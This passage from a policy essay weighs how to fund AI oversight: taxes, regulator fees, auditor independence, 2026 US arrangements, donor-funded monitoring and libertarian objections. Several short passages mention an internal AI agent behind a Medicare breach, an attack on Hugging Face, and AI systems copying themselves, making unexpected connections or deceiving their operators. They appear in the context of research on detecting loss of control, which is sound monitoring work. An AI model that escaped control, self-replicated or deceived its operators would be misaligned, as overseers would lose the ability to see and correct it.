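This tax base has two weaknesses. Frontier developers rent compute from some of these companies, so they would bear part of the tax through higher prices, but cloud customers who have nothing to do with frontier AI would bear part of it too. Capital spending is also volatile. If it halved, tax revenue would halve too, but the models already in use would need as much testing as before.

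Faivre and Cen describe several drawbacks of AI taxes. A tax could slow investment and growth, or push data centres and reported profits into other countries. Small firms and poorer customers could end up bearing its cost. Companies can avoid it by relabelling their products to escape a definition of AI, or by staying just below a threshold. Many harms are hard to measure, so the tax rate may be wrong, and a firm that has paid may feel entitled to carry on causing harm. For some harms, such as loss of privacy, they think a tax may be wrong in principle because it puts a price on violating a right. The companies also have far more resources for lobbying than the people the tax is supposed to help, and may get it weakened.

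Most of these problems shrink as the tax rate falls. Nobody would move a data centre abroad to save $5.50 a chip. A tax that small also wouldn't discourage anything, so it makes sense only as a way to raise money. But the lobbying problem doesn't shrink, because a company that dislikes being tested has a reason to fight the fund however little it costs.

### Fees on regulated firms

A fee is narrower than a tax on AI, since only the firms under supervision pay it. American regulators have charged such fees for decades. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission must recover nearly all of its budget from the companies it licenses, apart from some activities that Congress excludes. Its 2025 budget was about $944 million, and the annual fee for an operating reactor was roughly $5 million. Congress decides how much the commission may spend, so the companies that pay the fees don't control its budget.

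Drug companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review new medicines since 1992. The fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.3 million in fiscal year 2025, and fees fund roughly two-thirds of the agency's work on human drugs. The FDA may collect them only if Congress keeps its own appropriation above a floor. An AI levy with the same condition would be harder to use as an excuse for cutting CAISI's tax funding. One weakness of the drug fees is that Congress must renew them every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the industry.

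Tobacco fees are simpler. They pay for all of the FDA's tobacco regulation, and companies share the bill according to their sales. Since 2019 the law has fixed the total at $712 million a year without adjusting for inflation, so by 2025 it bought about a fifth less. The law also lists the kinds of product whose makers must pay. E-cigarettes are not included, so as of 2025 e-cigarette companies paid none of these fees, even though they took up a great deal of the regulator's time. AI changes faster than tobacco, so a levy that named today's training methods could soon miss the companies that most need oversight.

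The European Union charges very large online platforms and search engines a fee for their supervision, and two companies have successfully challenged how it was calculated. The European Commission charged about €45 million in total for 2023, splitting the cost by average monthly users and capping each company's share at 0.05 percent of its worldwide annual profit. Meta and TikTok sued, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that set their fees. The Commission had set out its method for counting users in those decisions instead of in a delegated act, which the European Parliament or the member states can block. The court did not reject the fee itself, and it left the charges in place for up to a year so that the Commission could correct the procedure.

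Meta had also complained that platforms making a loss paid nothing, however many users they had. That would be a serious flaw in a fee on AI companies, because a fee capped by profit would have collected nothing from OpenAI in the years when it was losing billions of dollars.

### Does paying the regulator buy leniency?

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often get the regulation they want, because a rule matters a great deal to each firm and very little to each member of the public. Firms can capture a regulator without bribing anyone, because they supply information and experts and may later hire the regulator's staff. Frontier developers don't fund CAISI but have all of these advantages over it, so paying for oversight with taxes doesn't prevent capture. Fees add another danger,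 because a regulator may lose income if a firm leaves its supervision.

The clearest warning comes from American banking. The Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from the savings banks it regulated, and a bank could switch to another regulator by changing its charter. Washington Mutual supplied 12 to 15 percent of the office's revenue. According to a 2011 report by a US Senate subcommittee, examiners found more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank between 2004 and 2008, but the office took no public enforcement action over its lending. The bank's collapse in September 2008 was the largest bank failure in American history. The case doesn't prove that fees caused the leniency, since regulators that did not depend on this bank also missed the danger in mortgage lending.

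The evidence on drug fees is more mixed. In return for the fees, the FDA accepted deadlines for its decisions. Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have later safety problems than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data. If the finding is right, the harm came from the deadlines the industry bargained for, and fees without deadlines might have avoided it.

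Fees can also give a regulator a reason to be slow. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission bills applicants more than $300 for each hour of review, and its critics have long complained that this rewards delay. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to set fixed deadlines for licensing decisions and to enforce them by capping the hourly fees.

An AI levy would have unusually few payers. If six developers split the bill equally, each would supply about 17 percent of the regulator's income, a larger share than Washington Mutual supplied to its regulator. But developers could not choose a more lenient regulator as easily as a bank could. If the law also split the full cost among the remaining firms whenever one left, those firms would pay more and the regulator's budget would not shrink.

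### Auditors chosen by the companies they audit

Companies can also pay examiners directly. This is convenient for AI tests, which use a lot of compute, because a developer can run them on its own machines. But an auditor who wants to work for the company again has a reason to please it.

The best evidence on this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where polluting plants had to hire and pay their own environmental auditors. Esther Duflo and three colleagues ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants there, published in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports. Auditors under the usual system kept reporting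 emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was often above it. Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants then cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the payment and how much from random assignment or the repeat measurements. A study of credit ratings better isolates the effect of who pays. Moody's began charging the companies that issued bonds in 1970, while Standard & Poor's went on charging investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), by John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, found that Moody's rated the same bonds higher on average than Standard & Poor's did, and that the gap disappeared once Standard & Poor's also began charging issuers.

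An AI audit leaves at least as much room for judgment as a bond rating does. A second technician can check a smoke reading by repeating it, but whether a developer's plan for preventing catastrophes is good enough is partly a matter of opinion, and it is hard to prove that a generous opinion is dishonest.

### The arrangements of 2026

The main American arrangements differ in who pays and who chooses the examiner, and some of them leave one or both questions open.

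| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the examiner |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | Presumably the developer | Presumably the developer |
| California SB 53, since January 2026 | The developer, if it hires one | The developer, which need not hire one |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Large frontier developers, in shares | The state, which uses its own office |
| Evaluators embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI | Not yet clear | The company decides whom to admit |
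| White House accord | Presumably the company | The company |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft | Presumably the developer | Presumably the developer, from auditors with a federal licence |

New York has gone furthest in making companies pay a public body. Under the RAISE Act, as the New York State Senate printed it, the state's Department of Financial Services charges large frontier developers "pro rata shares" of all direct and indirect costs of administering the law. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without paying their share, and late payers can owe a penalty equal to the overdue amount. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that earlier versions of the bill had no such charge and that California's law has none.

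The act sets no ceiling on the total and doesn't define "pro rata", so the shares could be based on revenue or compute, or every developer could pay the same. European law doesn't apply in New York, but Meta and TikTok's case suggests that large companies will scrutinize how a regulator calculates their bills. The department's new AI office can make rules, and it would be wise to set the formula in a formal rule before it sends the first bill.

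That office, known as DIGIT, opened a registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). From January, developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and send summaries of some risk assessments every quarter. But the act requires no outside audit, since legislators removed the original bill's requirement that large developers retain third-party auditors. DIGIT will therefore depend heavily on what the companies report about themselves.

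Taxpayers will probably still pay for part of the work, because the levy appears to cover only the department's own costs. The state's Attorney General brings the lawsuits for fines, which can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November.

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that Illinois requires independent audits of whether developers comply with its law. California requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, but leaves outside audits optional. AB 1405, a California bill from 2025, would create a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. A register would help audit buyers avoid bad auditors, but it would do less to stop buyers who want a lenient one.

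On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed the White House accord, under which each company should partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator to check whether the controls on its models work. An independent committee of the company's board would oversee the auditor's reports. According to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, the agreement names no auditors and sets no detailed standards for what they must test, and no federal agency supervises compliance. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, adds that the companies will meet regularly to develop standards. The companies will therefore choose their own auditors and help write the standards for the audits.

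Auditors have complained about this too. Avani Desai is chief executive of Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who audits the AI auditors. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor argues that a credible audit market would protect careful auditors from competitors who undercut them. Both have a business interest in rules that would raise the standard and probably the price. Still, their criticism carries some weight, because they think the accord is too loose even though they would profit from it.

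Embedded evaluators would see more than an annual auditor does. The news agency ANI reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed in September to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and that Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. The agent behind the Medicare breach was internal, so an examiner who tested only OpenAI's public products would not have found it. But a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can also ask them to leave, and knowing this could make them write less bluntly.

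A better arrangement would copy Gujarat's. Developers would pay into a common fund, a public body would assign the auditors and set their fees, and a second team would recheck some of the results. This wouldn't have to cost the companies more than hiring auditors themselves. New York already has the common fund and Illinois has the audits, so state legislators would mostly be combining measures they have already accepted. The practical obstacles are that few people are qualified to audit a frontier developer, many of them have worked for one, and rotating auditors means showing valuable secrets to more outsiders.

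### What donors can do

Donors can move faster than legislatures, and they don't need the companies' agreement. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) asked how outsiders could detect a deployed AI system operating beyond human control. They reviewed research from several fields and interviewed 14 specialists in areas such as AI security, cyber defence and the monitoring of weapons programmes. They expect the most important step to be sustained funding for independent monitoring from outside the industry. They propose an international body independent of frontier developers and any single government, and they think philanthropy could pay to start it now.

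Much of its work would use open sources. Analysts would collect conversations in which users had publicly reported deceptive behaviour by an AI system, as the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, already does. They would look for signs that a system had made unexpected connections or copied itself to other machines, and compare what a system told its operators with what it did. Bollinger and colleagues call their methods exploratory. In June 2026 they knew of no confirmed loss of control to test them on, and OpenAI did not disclose the attack on Hugging Face until the following month.

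A monitoring body is easier to start than to sustain. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund committed about $160 million in its first months, some of it to AI safety. That November the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt, the fund's staff resigned, and groups that were counting on its grants had to look for other funding. If a monitoring body lost its funding this way and closed, its records could have a gap of several years, which would make it harder to tell whether incidents were becoming more common.

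Donors' money isn't always independent of the industry either. Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the largest funders of AI safety work, were both early investors in Anthropic. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations but uses free computing credits from them. These ties don't show bias, and both donors have funded critics of Anthropic, but they mean that a monitoring body would have to publish who pays for it and what those people own.

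Voters have no say in what donors choose to monitor, yet taxpayers cover part of the cost. A wealthy donor in the United States can deduct gifts to charity from taxable income, saving roughly a third of the gift in federal tax. New York is trying a mixture. Its new centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' safety plans. The Paypers reports that the state announced the centre with $55 million in donations and capital. That is five and a half times CAISI's yearly budget, although it is a starting sum rather than an annual one.

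Donors also can't make anyone hand over data. Bollinger and colleagues say that many of the most useful signs that people have lost control of an AI system are in private records, such as the logs of developers and cloud providers. They rate the chance of spotting a system's unexpected connections or copies as low using open sources and high with a regulator's access. Even if a foundation paid the analysts, a legislature would have to give them the right to see the logs.

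## Why do libertarians object to paying for it through taxes?

Many libertarians object both to paying for AI oversight through taxes and to giving the state power over companies' records. They think forcing peaceful people to do anything needs a very strong justification, and they count taxation as force because people who refuse to pay face fines or prison.

People often confuse three complaints about tax-funded oversight. The first is that taxation wrongs people whatever the money buys. The second is that governments monitor badly and their agencies keep growing. The third is that making people pay for their own monitoring wrongs them further. Changing who pays can resolve one complaint without resolving the others.

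| Source of money | Who is forced to pay? | Does the government still monitor? | Do people pay for monitoring of themselves? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General revenue | Taxpayers | Yes | Only if it covers ordinary users |
| Levy on developers | Developers | Yes | Developers do, and customers may through prices |
| Auditors that developers must hire | Developers | Less, since private auditors do most of the work | Developers do |
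| Donations | Nobody directly | Only if the donors fund a public body | No |
| Insurance or certification that developers buy by choice | Nobody | No | Only by choice |

A levy on developers spares other taxpayers, but the government still does the monitoring, and developers now pay to be monitored. Voluntary insurance and certification address all three complaints, but a developer can refuse them.

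### Taxes as forced labour

The best-known argument that taxation is wrong in itself comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who wrote in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that taxing earnings from labour is "on a par with forced labor". He starts from the idea that people have rights that limit what anyone may do to them, even for a good purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* explains that, on his view, these limits are strict enough to forbid killing one innocent person even if that is the only way to stop a murderer from killing three others.

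Nozick argues that if the government takes the earnings of five hours' work, it has in effect made you work five hours for somebody else's purposes. Most people would object to a law that made everyone work five extra hours a week for the needy, and he thinks they should object to the tax for the same reason. He adds that the tax falls on a man who likes films and has to earn the price of a ticket, but not on a man who is content to look at sunsets, although both are only trying to enjoy their free time.

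One reply is that nobody has to earn a taxable income. Nozick answers that the state has deliberately used the threat of force to limit people to paying the tax or living at subsistence level. He connects the argument to self-ownership, each person's right to decide what becomes of him and to keep the benefits of what he does. He says that if other people can decide what your work is for, they have become part-owners of you.

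He doesn't think a democratic vote solves this problem. Mises Wire gives a version of his reasoning in which a slave owner hands his rights to a hundred of his former slaves, and the ninety least productive vote to take 40 percent of the other ten's income. The ten also voted, but they still work for others under threat.

The libertarian objection applies even though AI testing is cheap. CAISI costs each American 3 cents a year, which someone paid $30 an hour earns in three and a half seconds. But Nozick belongs to a tradition that regards stealing even a penny as a violation of someone's rights.

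The best reply is probably Liam Murphy and Thomas Nagel's in *The Myth of Ownership* (2002). What people earn before tax depends on courts, contracts and police, and taxes pay for those. So the state isn't taking from an income that people would have had without taxes. Even if people have rights before there is any state, as Nozick would argue, it's hard to say what five hours of a programmer's work would earn without one.

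In a footnote, Nozick says he isn't sure whether taxation is forced labour or only closely resembles it. Salsman reports that Nozick later amended the view and endorsed inheritance taxes. Others, including Moore (2021) in *Taxation, Forced Labor, and Theft*, still defend the original claim.

Nozick objected to taxes that move money from some people to others. Inspecting a dangerous training run looks more like police work, which protects the people who pay for it.

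### May a minimal state inspect a training run?

Nozick thought that the only legitimate state was a minimal one, which protects people against force, theft and fraud, enforces contracts, and does nothing else. On his view, whether the state may inspect AI depends largely on whether inspection counts as protection.

In his chapter on risk, he says risky acts pose a problem because they may turn out to harm nobody. Banning every act that might hurt someone would stop people from driving, but letting people risk their neighbours' lives also seems wrong. He considers three policies: ban the act, allow it if the people actually harmed receive compensation, or allow it if everyone exposed to the risk receives compensation.

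A developer can't compensate the victims of a disaster that kills them. Even if it were allowed to pay everyone in advance for the risk instead, whether it could afford to would depend heavily on how dangerous the training run is. At $10 million a life, a 1 percent risk of killing every American would cost $100,000 a person, or $34 trillion in all, which no company could pay. A one-in-a-million risk would cost $10 a person, or $3.4 billion, which a large developer might manage.

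Nozick admits that he can't say how large a risk must be before imposing it violates someone's rights, and he found no satisfactory answer in other natural-rights theorists. This gap is serious for AI, because people's estimates of the risk differ by a factor of a thousand or more. But if the size of the risk determines whether a developer may go ahead, there is a good case for letting someone measure it.

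Nozick adds a condition he calls the principle of compensation. If you stop someone from doing something that only might harm you, you may owe them compensation for the disadvantage this causes. His example is an epileptic who is forbidden to drive. Almost everyone drives, so the ban puts the epileptic at a real disadvantage, and the people it makes safer should help pay for taxis. But he says a factory's neighbours owe its owner nothing for stopping a dangerous manufacturing process, because running such a process isn't part of ordinary life and the owner can make money in other ways.

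A frontier developer is much more like the factory owner than the epileptic. Very few people train models with 10^26 operations, and a company that can't do so for six months can still sell the models it has. Under Nozick's principle, the public would probably owe it nothing for the delay. But ordinary users would have a claim to compensation if a rule stopped them from using AI tools that most of their competitors relied on.

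The argument so far is about bans. Inspection is milder, and it seems odd to say that a state may forbid a training run but may not allow it on condition that someone checks it. Nozick discusses something close to inspection, which he calls "preventive restraint". It includes making people report regularly to an official because they might be dangerous. He is wary of it, but thinks it may be legitimate if a harmful process is already running and needs no further bad decision from anybody, but not if the harm depends on somebody's later choice to do wrong.

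This distinction separates two AI dangers that regulators usually treat together. If a model might escape control during training, its developer has already set the risky process going, so Nozick's reasoning supports inspecting the model. A model that a terrorist might misuse after release is dangerous only if the terrorist decides to use it, so Nozick's reasoning gives much less support to restricting the developer. It isn't clear what he would say about an AI agent that makes harmful choices of its own, because the wrongdoers he had in mind in his 1974 book were people.

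### Could it tax people for the inspection?

Scholars disagree about whether Nozick's minimal state can tax at all. According to an older article, also called *Taxation, Forced Labor, and Theft*, Nozick accepts whatever taxes the minimal state needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says his minimal state imposes no taxes and works more like a company that sells protection to clients. If that's right, the state could offer AI inspection as part of its service, but people who didn't buy it would be just as safe from extinction as those who did, so the free-rider problem would come back.

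The encyclopedia also describes how Nozick could have accepted some taxes. In his chapter on risk, he treats a right mostly as a claim to compensation, so others may sometimes infringe it without your consent if they leave you no worse off. A tax could meet that condition if the protection it paid for was worth at least as much to each taxpayer as the tax. For a $100 million programme, this again means lowering each person's yearly risk of death by at least one in 34 million.

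This condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because it applies to every taxpayer separately, whereas Jones's model covers only what is best for a typical person. Someone who would get no benefit could still object. Later in the book, when Nozick discusses taxation, he treats rights as much stronger, so that taking a person's earnings without consent is wrong even if the person gets something in return. That standard rules out the inspection tax, although the earlier chapter's standard allows it.

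A levy on developers avoids most of this difficulty. Nozick concludes that it is fairest for airlines and airports, and ultimately their passengers, to bear the cost of aircraft noise, because they benefit from the flights. By the same reasoning, developers and their customers should pay to control the risks of AI. A follower of Nozick therefore has a fairly good case for compulsory inspection of the riskiest training runs at the developer's expense, and a weaker case for funding it from income tax.

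### Libertarians who reject every state

The economist Murray Rothbard thought Nozick conceded too much. Rothbard was an anarchist who wanted private companies to compete in protecting people's rights. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he objected to even a minimal state mainly because it is funded by taxes and uses force to suppress or control its competitors. By this standard, a levy on AI developers would be as bad as an income tax, and a government monopoly on inspection would be wrong even if donors paid for it.

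Rothbard was also much stricter than Nozick about when a risk justifies force. In *The Ethics of Liberty* (1982) he allowed people to use force against a threat only when it was direct and immediate, and someone had begun to act on it. A training run with an uncertain chance of disaster would hardly ever qualify. This rule works tolerably well for burglars, because a court can deal with a burglar afterwards. No court could act after a disaster that killed everyone, and by the time the threat was immediate enough for Rothbard, it would probably be too late to stop it.

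The anarchist philosopher Michael Huemer starts from ordinary moral judgments instead of absolute rights. In *The Problem of Political Authority* (2013) he imagines a villager who catches vandals, locks them in his basement and demands that his neighbours pay him for the service. Nearly everyone would think the villager had no right to the money, even if he had made the village safer. Huemer asks why a government has the right to do these things if the villager does not.

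But Huemer makes an exception for emergencies. If a lifeboat is sinking and the passengers won't bail out the water, he thinks one of them may force the others to help. That passenger may use only as much force as the emergency requires, and only for a plan that will probably work.

Today's AI testing is hard to justify by this standard. CAISI can't stop a dangerous model, so its work may not amount to bailing. The $10 million is also small enough for donors to pay, so nobody needs to force taxpayers to. Huemer's exception fits a huge programme better than a small one, provided that the danger is real and the programme would work, but few libertarians would find that reassuring.

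### Do governments monitor badly?

Many libertarians care less about the morality of taxes than about what governments do with the money. Friedrich Hayek gave them one of their main arguments in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He argued that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of people, and that much of it is too local and short-lived for a central office to collect. Prices let people use one another's knowledge without gathering it in one place.

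An AI inspector has a version of this problem. The engineers who train a model know a lot about how it behaves and which of their safeguards are weak, and much of this never gets into a report. A legal threshold such as 10^26 operations may be out of date by the time a legislature passes it.

However, Hayek's argument for markets depends on prices, and nobody buys or sells the risk that a model poses to strangers, so developers can't learn from prices how much that risk matters to those strangers. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Hayek accepted that a government might ban poisonous substances or require precautions in using them, if doing so did more good than harm. His argument is a good reason to prefer several competing testers over one official checklist, but it doesn't show that models should go untested.

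The economist William Niskanen, who later chaired the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, explained why agencies might grow too large. In *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), he assumed that the head of an agency wants the biggest possible budget and knows much better than the legislators who fund it what the work costs. The agency can then make them a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

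Suppose each test of an AI model costs $1 million. The first is worth $1.95 million to the legislature, and each further test is worth $100,000 less than the one before. The legislature should stop after ten tests, because the eleventh is worth only $950,000. But twenty tests are worth $20 million in total, exactly what they cost, so an agency that could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer could get money for all twenty. The last ten tests would use up everything the public gained from the first ten.

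CAISI has not behaved like this so far. Its budget stayed flat for three years, and Obernolte withdrew his own proposal for a much larger one. Legislators can also compare its costs with those of Britain's institute and of private evaluators, which makes it harder for CAISI to make them a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Niskanen revised his theory in 1991, arguing that agency heads care mostly about the part of the budget they can spend freely. Still, CAISI is only a few years old, and three flat budgets are little evidence of what would happen after a frightening incident.

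A regulator's power can grow even when its budget doesn't. Kevin Frazier, an adjunct fellow at Cato, describes how this happened in finance in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (2026). Some AI companies and legislators want to copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that supervises American stockbrokers. According to Frazier, Congress left the stock exchanges largely to govern themselves in 1934, with a federal commission to step in if needed. In 1975 Congress gave the commission much more power to review and change the exchanges' rules, and the commission came to control much of what the private regulators did.

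Frazier concedes that some of this growth was justified because self-regulation had left gaps. This makes the history a weaker warning, since a regulator that gains power after real failures may be doing what the public wants. His constitutional argument is stronger. If a private AI regulator could keep a company's model off the market, courts would probably require the government to supervise the regulator closely, so Congress can't avoid creating a powerful public regulator just by calling it private.

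### The Fable episode

The clearest recent example of what libertarians fear involved almost no spending. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which Liu (2026) describes as the first federal framework for reviewing frontier models. The framework was voluntary, but when Anthropic decided to widen access to its Fable and Mythos models, the White House used export controls to bar foreign nationals from them, including those living in the United States. According to *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026), Anthropic found the ban so hard to carry out that it shut the models down. Fable returned weeks later with more restrictions, after private negotiations.

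Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at Cato, calls the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise". He thinks it may be worse than formal licensing, because the government published no standard for what made a model dangerous, gave Anthropic no regular way to appeal, and could use the same power against any company it disliked. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* argues for mandatory review of frontier models before release, but it also warns that politicized decisions could let dangerous models through.

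But Londoño's example doesn't show that taxpayers should spend less on testing, because the White House was using export controls and would have had the same powers if CAISI's budget had been zero. He complains that the government relied on verbal evidence and produced no report of an expert evaluation. A well-funded public testing body that had to publish its findings could have given Anthropic something specific to dispute. The danger came from unchecked power, and cutting the testers' budget would have removed one of the few possible checks on it.

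### Paying to be watched

The complaint about paying for one's own monitoring resembles an older complaint about being forced to pay for the spread of opinions one rejects. Thomas Jefferson made that older complaint in his statute on religious freedom, which Virginia adopted in 1786. Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky applied a similar idea to AI in a 2023 statement to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, saying the government was using "hard-earned tax dollars to surveil and censor your protected speech".

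Paul meant government agencies that paid for AI tools to search social media for disinformation. Other libertarian writers raised similar concerns that year. In *Proposition*, published in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, Bailey (2023) argued for regulating AI, above all the government's own facial recognition. In *State AI Task Forces Need to Protect Civil Liberties*, a brief for the free-market Mercatus Center, Skorup (2023) wanted police to get a warrant before taking privately held video. Skorup also objected to city rules in Atlanta and Houston that required some businesses to install cameras and give the police access to the recordings.

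None of this applies directly when a government tests OpenAI's models, because the taxpayers who help fund the test aren't being observed. The complaint would be much stronger if oversight extended to what people type into a chatbot. A law that made developers store those conversations for inspectors would resemble the camera rules, and customers would probably pay for the storage through their subscriptions.

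Even then, most of the wrong would be in the surveillance itself. Secretly watching innocent people would still be wrong if a billionaire paid for it. And if some monitoring is justified, it's hard to see why the people it covers should be the only ones excused from paying for it. Drivers pay for speed cameras through their taxes, and few think that makes the cameras unfair. When monitoring is unjustified, though, making its victims help pay for it adds to the wrong.

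### Could lawsuits, insurance or pledges replace the state?

Libertarians who oppose government inspection of AI usually still want some limits on developers, and they point to voluntary arrangements and the courts to provide them.

Nozick suggested a way to make lawsuits work for harms spread across many people. If a polluter does 20 cents' worth of damage to every American, no individual will bother to sue, although the total is about $68 million. Nozick would let any law firm sue on behalf of the public and keep any damages that nobody claimed. This could work quite well for AI products that cause many people a little harm.

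The threat of a lawsuit works badly for disasters large enough to bankrupt the developer. If every American died, the loss would be $3.4 quadrillion, but a company worth $1 trillion could lose at most $1 trillion. The threat would therefore give it about 0.03 percent of the incentive it should have for preventing such a disaster.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed a remedy in 2024. When an AI system does a small amount of harm in a way that could have led to a disaster, the court would add punitive damages for that risk. If an incident had carried a one-in-a-million chance of that $3.4 quadrillion loss, the developer would owe an extra $3.4 billion. But a jury would have to estimate that probability, and the method works only if a smaller accident comes first and somebody finds out about it. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took up to 54 days to find out.

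Government testing could also interfere with lawsuits. Londoño asks in *Cato's Londoño* (Cato Institute, 2026) whether a developer that made a false safety claim would still be liable if the government had approved its model. Legislators could easily add a clause that keeps the developer liable, and libertarians who rely on the courts have good reason to insist on one.

Insurance has a better record as private oversight. Hartford Steam Boiler, an American company founded in 1866, sent engineers to inspect the boilers it insured, because every explosion cost it money. Boilers exploded often enough for an insurer to learn the causes, and no single explosion could ruin the company. But insurers have no past AI catastrophes to learn from, and one could bankrupt all of them at once, so they would cap their payouts and have no financial reason to worry about losses above the cap.

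The nuclear industry ran into this problem early, when private insurers wouldn't cover the worst accidents. In 1957 Congress limited what reactor owners could owe for an accident, and the owners' combined cover is now about $16 billion. Critics, including libertarians, have long called the limit a subsidy because the public bears any costs above it.

Private certification has a similar weakness. Underwriters Laboratories has tested electrical products since 1894, and shops and insurers want to see its mark because a faulty lamp can burn down a building they own or insure. A buyer of AI services has much less reason to pay extra for a certificate that protects people on another continent.

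Assurance contracts deal with the free-rider problem more directly. People pledge money on condition that enough others do the same, and pay nothing if the total falls short. In 1998 the economist Alex Tabarrok improved on this by adding a bonus that the organiser pays to everyone who pledged if the campaign fails. Suppose the pledge is $100 and the bonus is $5. If you expect the campaign to fail even with your pledge, you gain $5 by pledging. If you expect it to fall one pledge short without you, you also gain by pledging, provided the result is worth more than $100 to you.

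But if you expect the plan to succeed anyway, you save $100 by staying out. The organiser could prevent this by requiring everyone to pledge, but then one person could block the plan by refusing, and among hundreds of millions of people, somebody always would.

The difficulty is smaller at CAISI's present size. Ten thousand people who each pledged $1,000 could match its yearly budget, so an assurance contract might be a sensible way to pay for independent testing, though it couldn't make a developer give the testers access.

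### How much oversight libertarians accept

Some libertarians would still leave AI mostly to the market. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* names Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, as holding this view. In 2024 Thierer proposed a "learning period" in which Congress would hold off new AI regulation. In 2025 libertarians disagreed about a related plan in Congress to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. According to *Reason*'s article *Strangling AI, One State at a Time*, some saw the plan's defeat as a win for federalism, while others feared that companies would face a costly patchwork of state rules. Paul was one of the 99 senators who voted to drop the plan.

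Cato's writers do accept that significant AI risks call for some action. Londoño thinks an approval system like the Food and Drug Administration's is deeply flawed, but he wants Congress to set up a legal regime for such risks, with clear standards and limits on the regulators. He writes in the *Washington Examiner* that a light touch doesn't mean doing nothing. Frazier goes further, describing the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control as real and saying that complexity is no excuse for inaction.

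Frazier would have Congress charter several private evaluation bodies, each specialising in one kind of risk and answering to a federal agency that already deals with it. CAISI would decide which models were covered and set the minimum tests. The private bodies could compete to find better methods, but only the government could force a company to hand over information, punish it or keep its model off the market. The plan applies Hayek's point about competition, but Frazier recognises that developers might look for the most lenient evaluator.

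Others would reduce the burden by covering fewer companies. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball, a former Mercatus fellow, and Ramakrishnan argue that the rules should apply to large AI developers rather than to particular models or uses. Such rules would leave small firms and hobbyists alone, which matters to libertarians at least as much as the cost.

Neither Frazier nor Londoño argues in these articles that taxing people for AI oversight is forced labour. They worry about arbitrary power, politics and incompetence, and those worries would be just as serious if developers or donors paid for all of it. Frazier doesn't say who should pay for his evaluators or for the agencies that supervise them. His plan would work with a levy, and Nozick's remarks about airports suggest that libertarians should prefer one.

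## Would effective oversight mean watching ordinary people?

Frazier's plan, like most plans for AI oversight, covers only a few companies, which is enough as long as only a few companies can build or run a dangerous AI system. If thousands of cloud customers could run one, overseers would need to know who those customers were. If anyone with a good home computer could, overseers would have to watch the general public to find the rare person who meant harm. How many people overseers must monitor therefore depends mostly on how fast AI capability spreads.

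### From a few firms to many

Training a frontier model takes a data centre that is hard to hide. A run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in the Obernolte–Trahan draft, would take 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips about nine and a half months. This assumes each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a typical rate in large training runs. Few organisations can afford this, and a government can identify them.

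But copying what a frontier developer has done takes less compute every year, because researchers keep finding more efficient ways to train models. Estimates of the rate differ widely. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues studied language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute required for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, an efficiency gain of roughly 3 times a year. In late 2025 Aaron Scher, an AI governance researcher, made a rough analysis of newer models and put the gain as high as 60 times a year.

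Ho's group measured how well models predict text, while Scher measured how much less compute later models needed to match earlier models' test scores. Followers can read about the leader's methods and train on the leader's outputs, so catching up is probably much easier than moving ahead. An overseer who wants to keep a dangerous capability from spreading widely should worry about the catching-up rate, even though the estimate of 60 is less reliable.

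The table shows how each rate would affect a model that first took 10^26 operations to train. The times are for 750 H100 chips, about the number that triggers a new American rule on renting them.

| Years later | Compute, at 3 times a year | Time on 750 chips | Compute, at 60 times a year | Time on 750 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10.6 years | 10^26 | 10.6 years |
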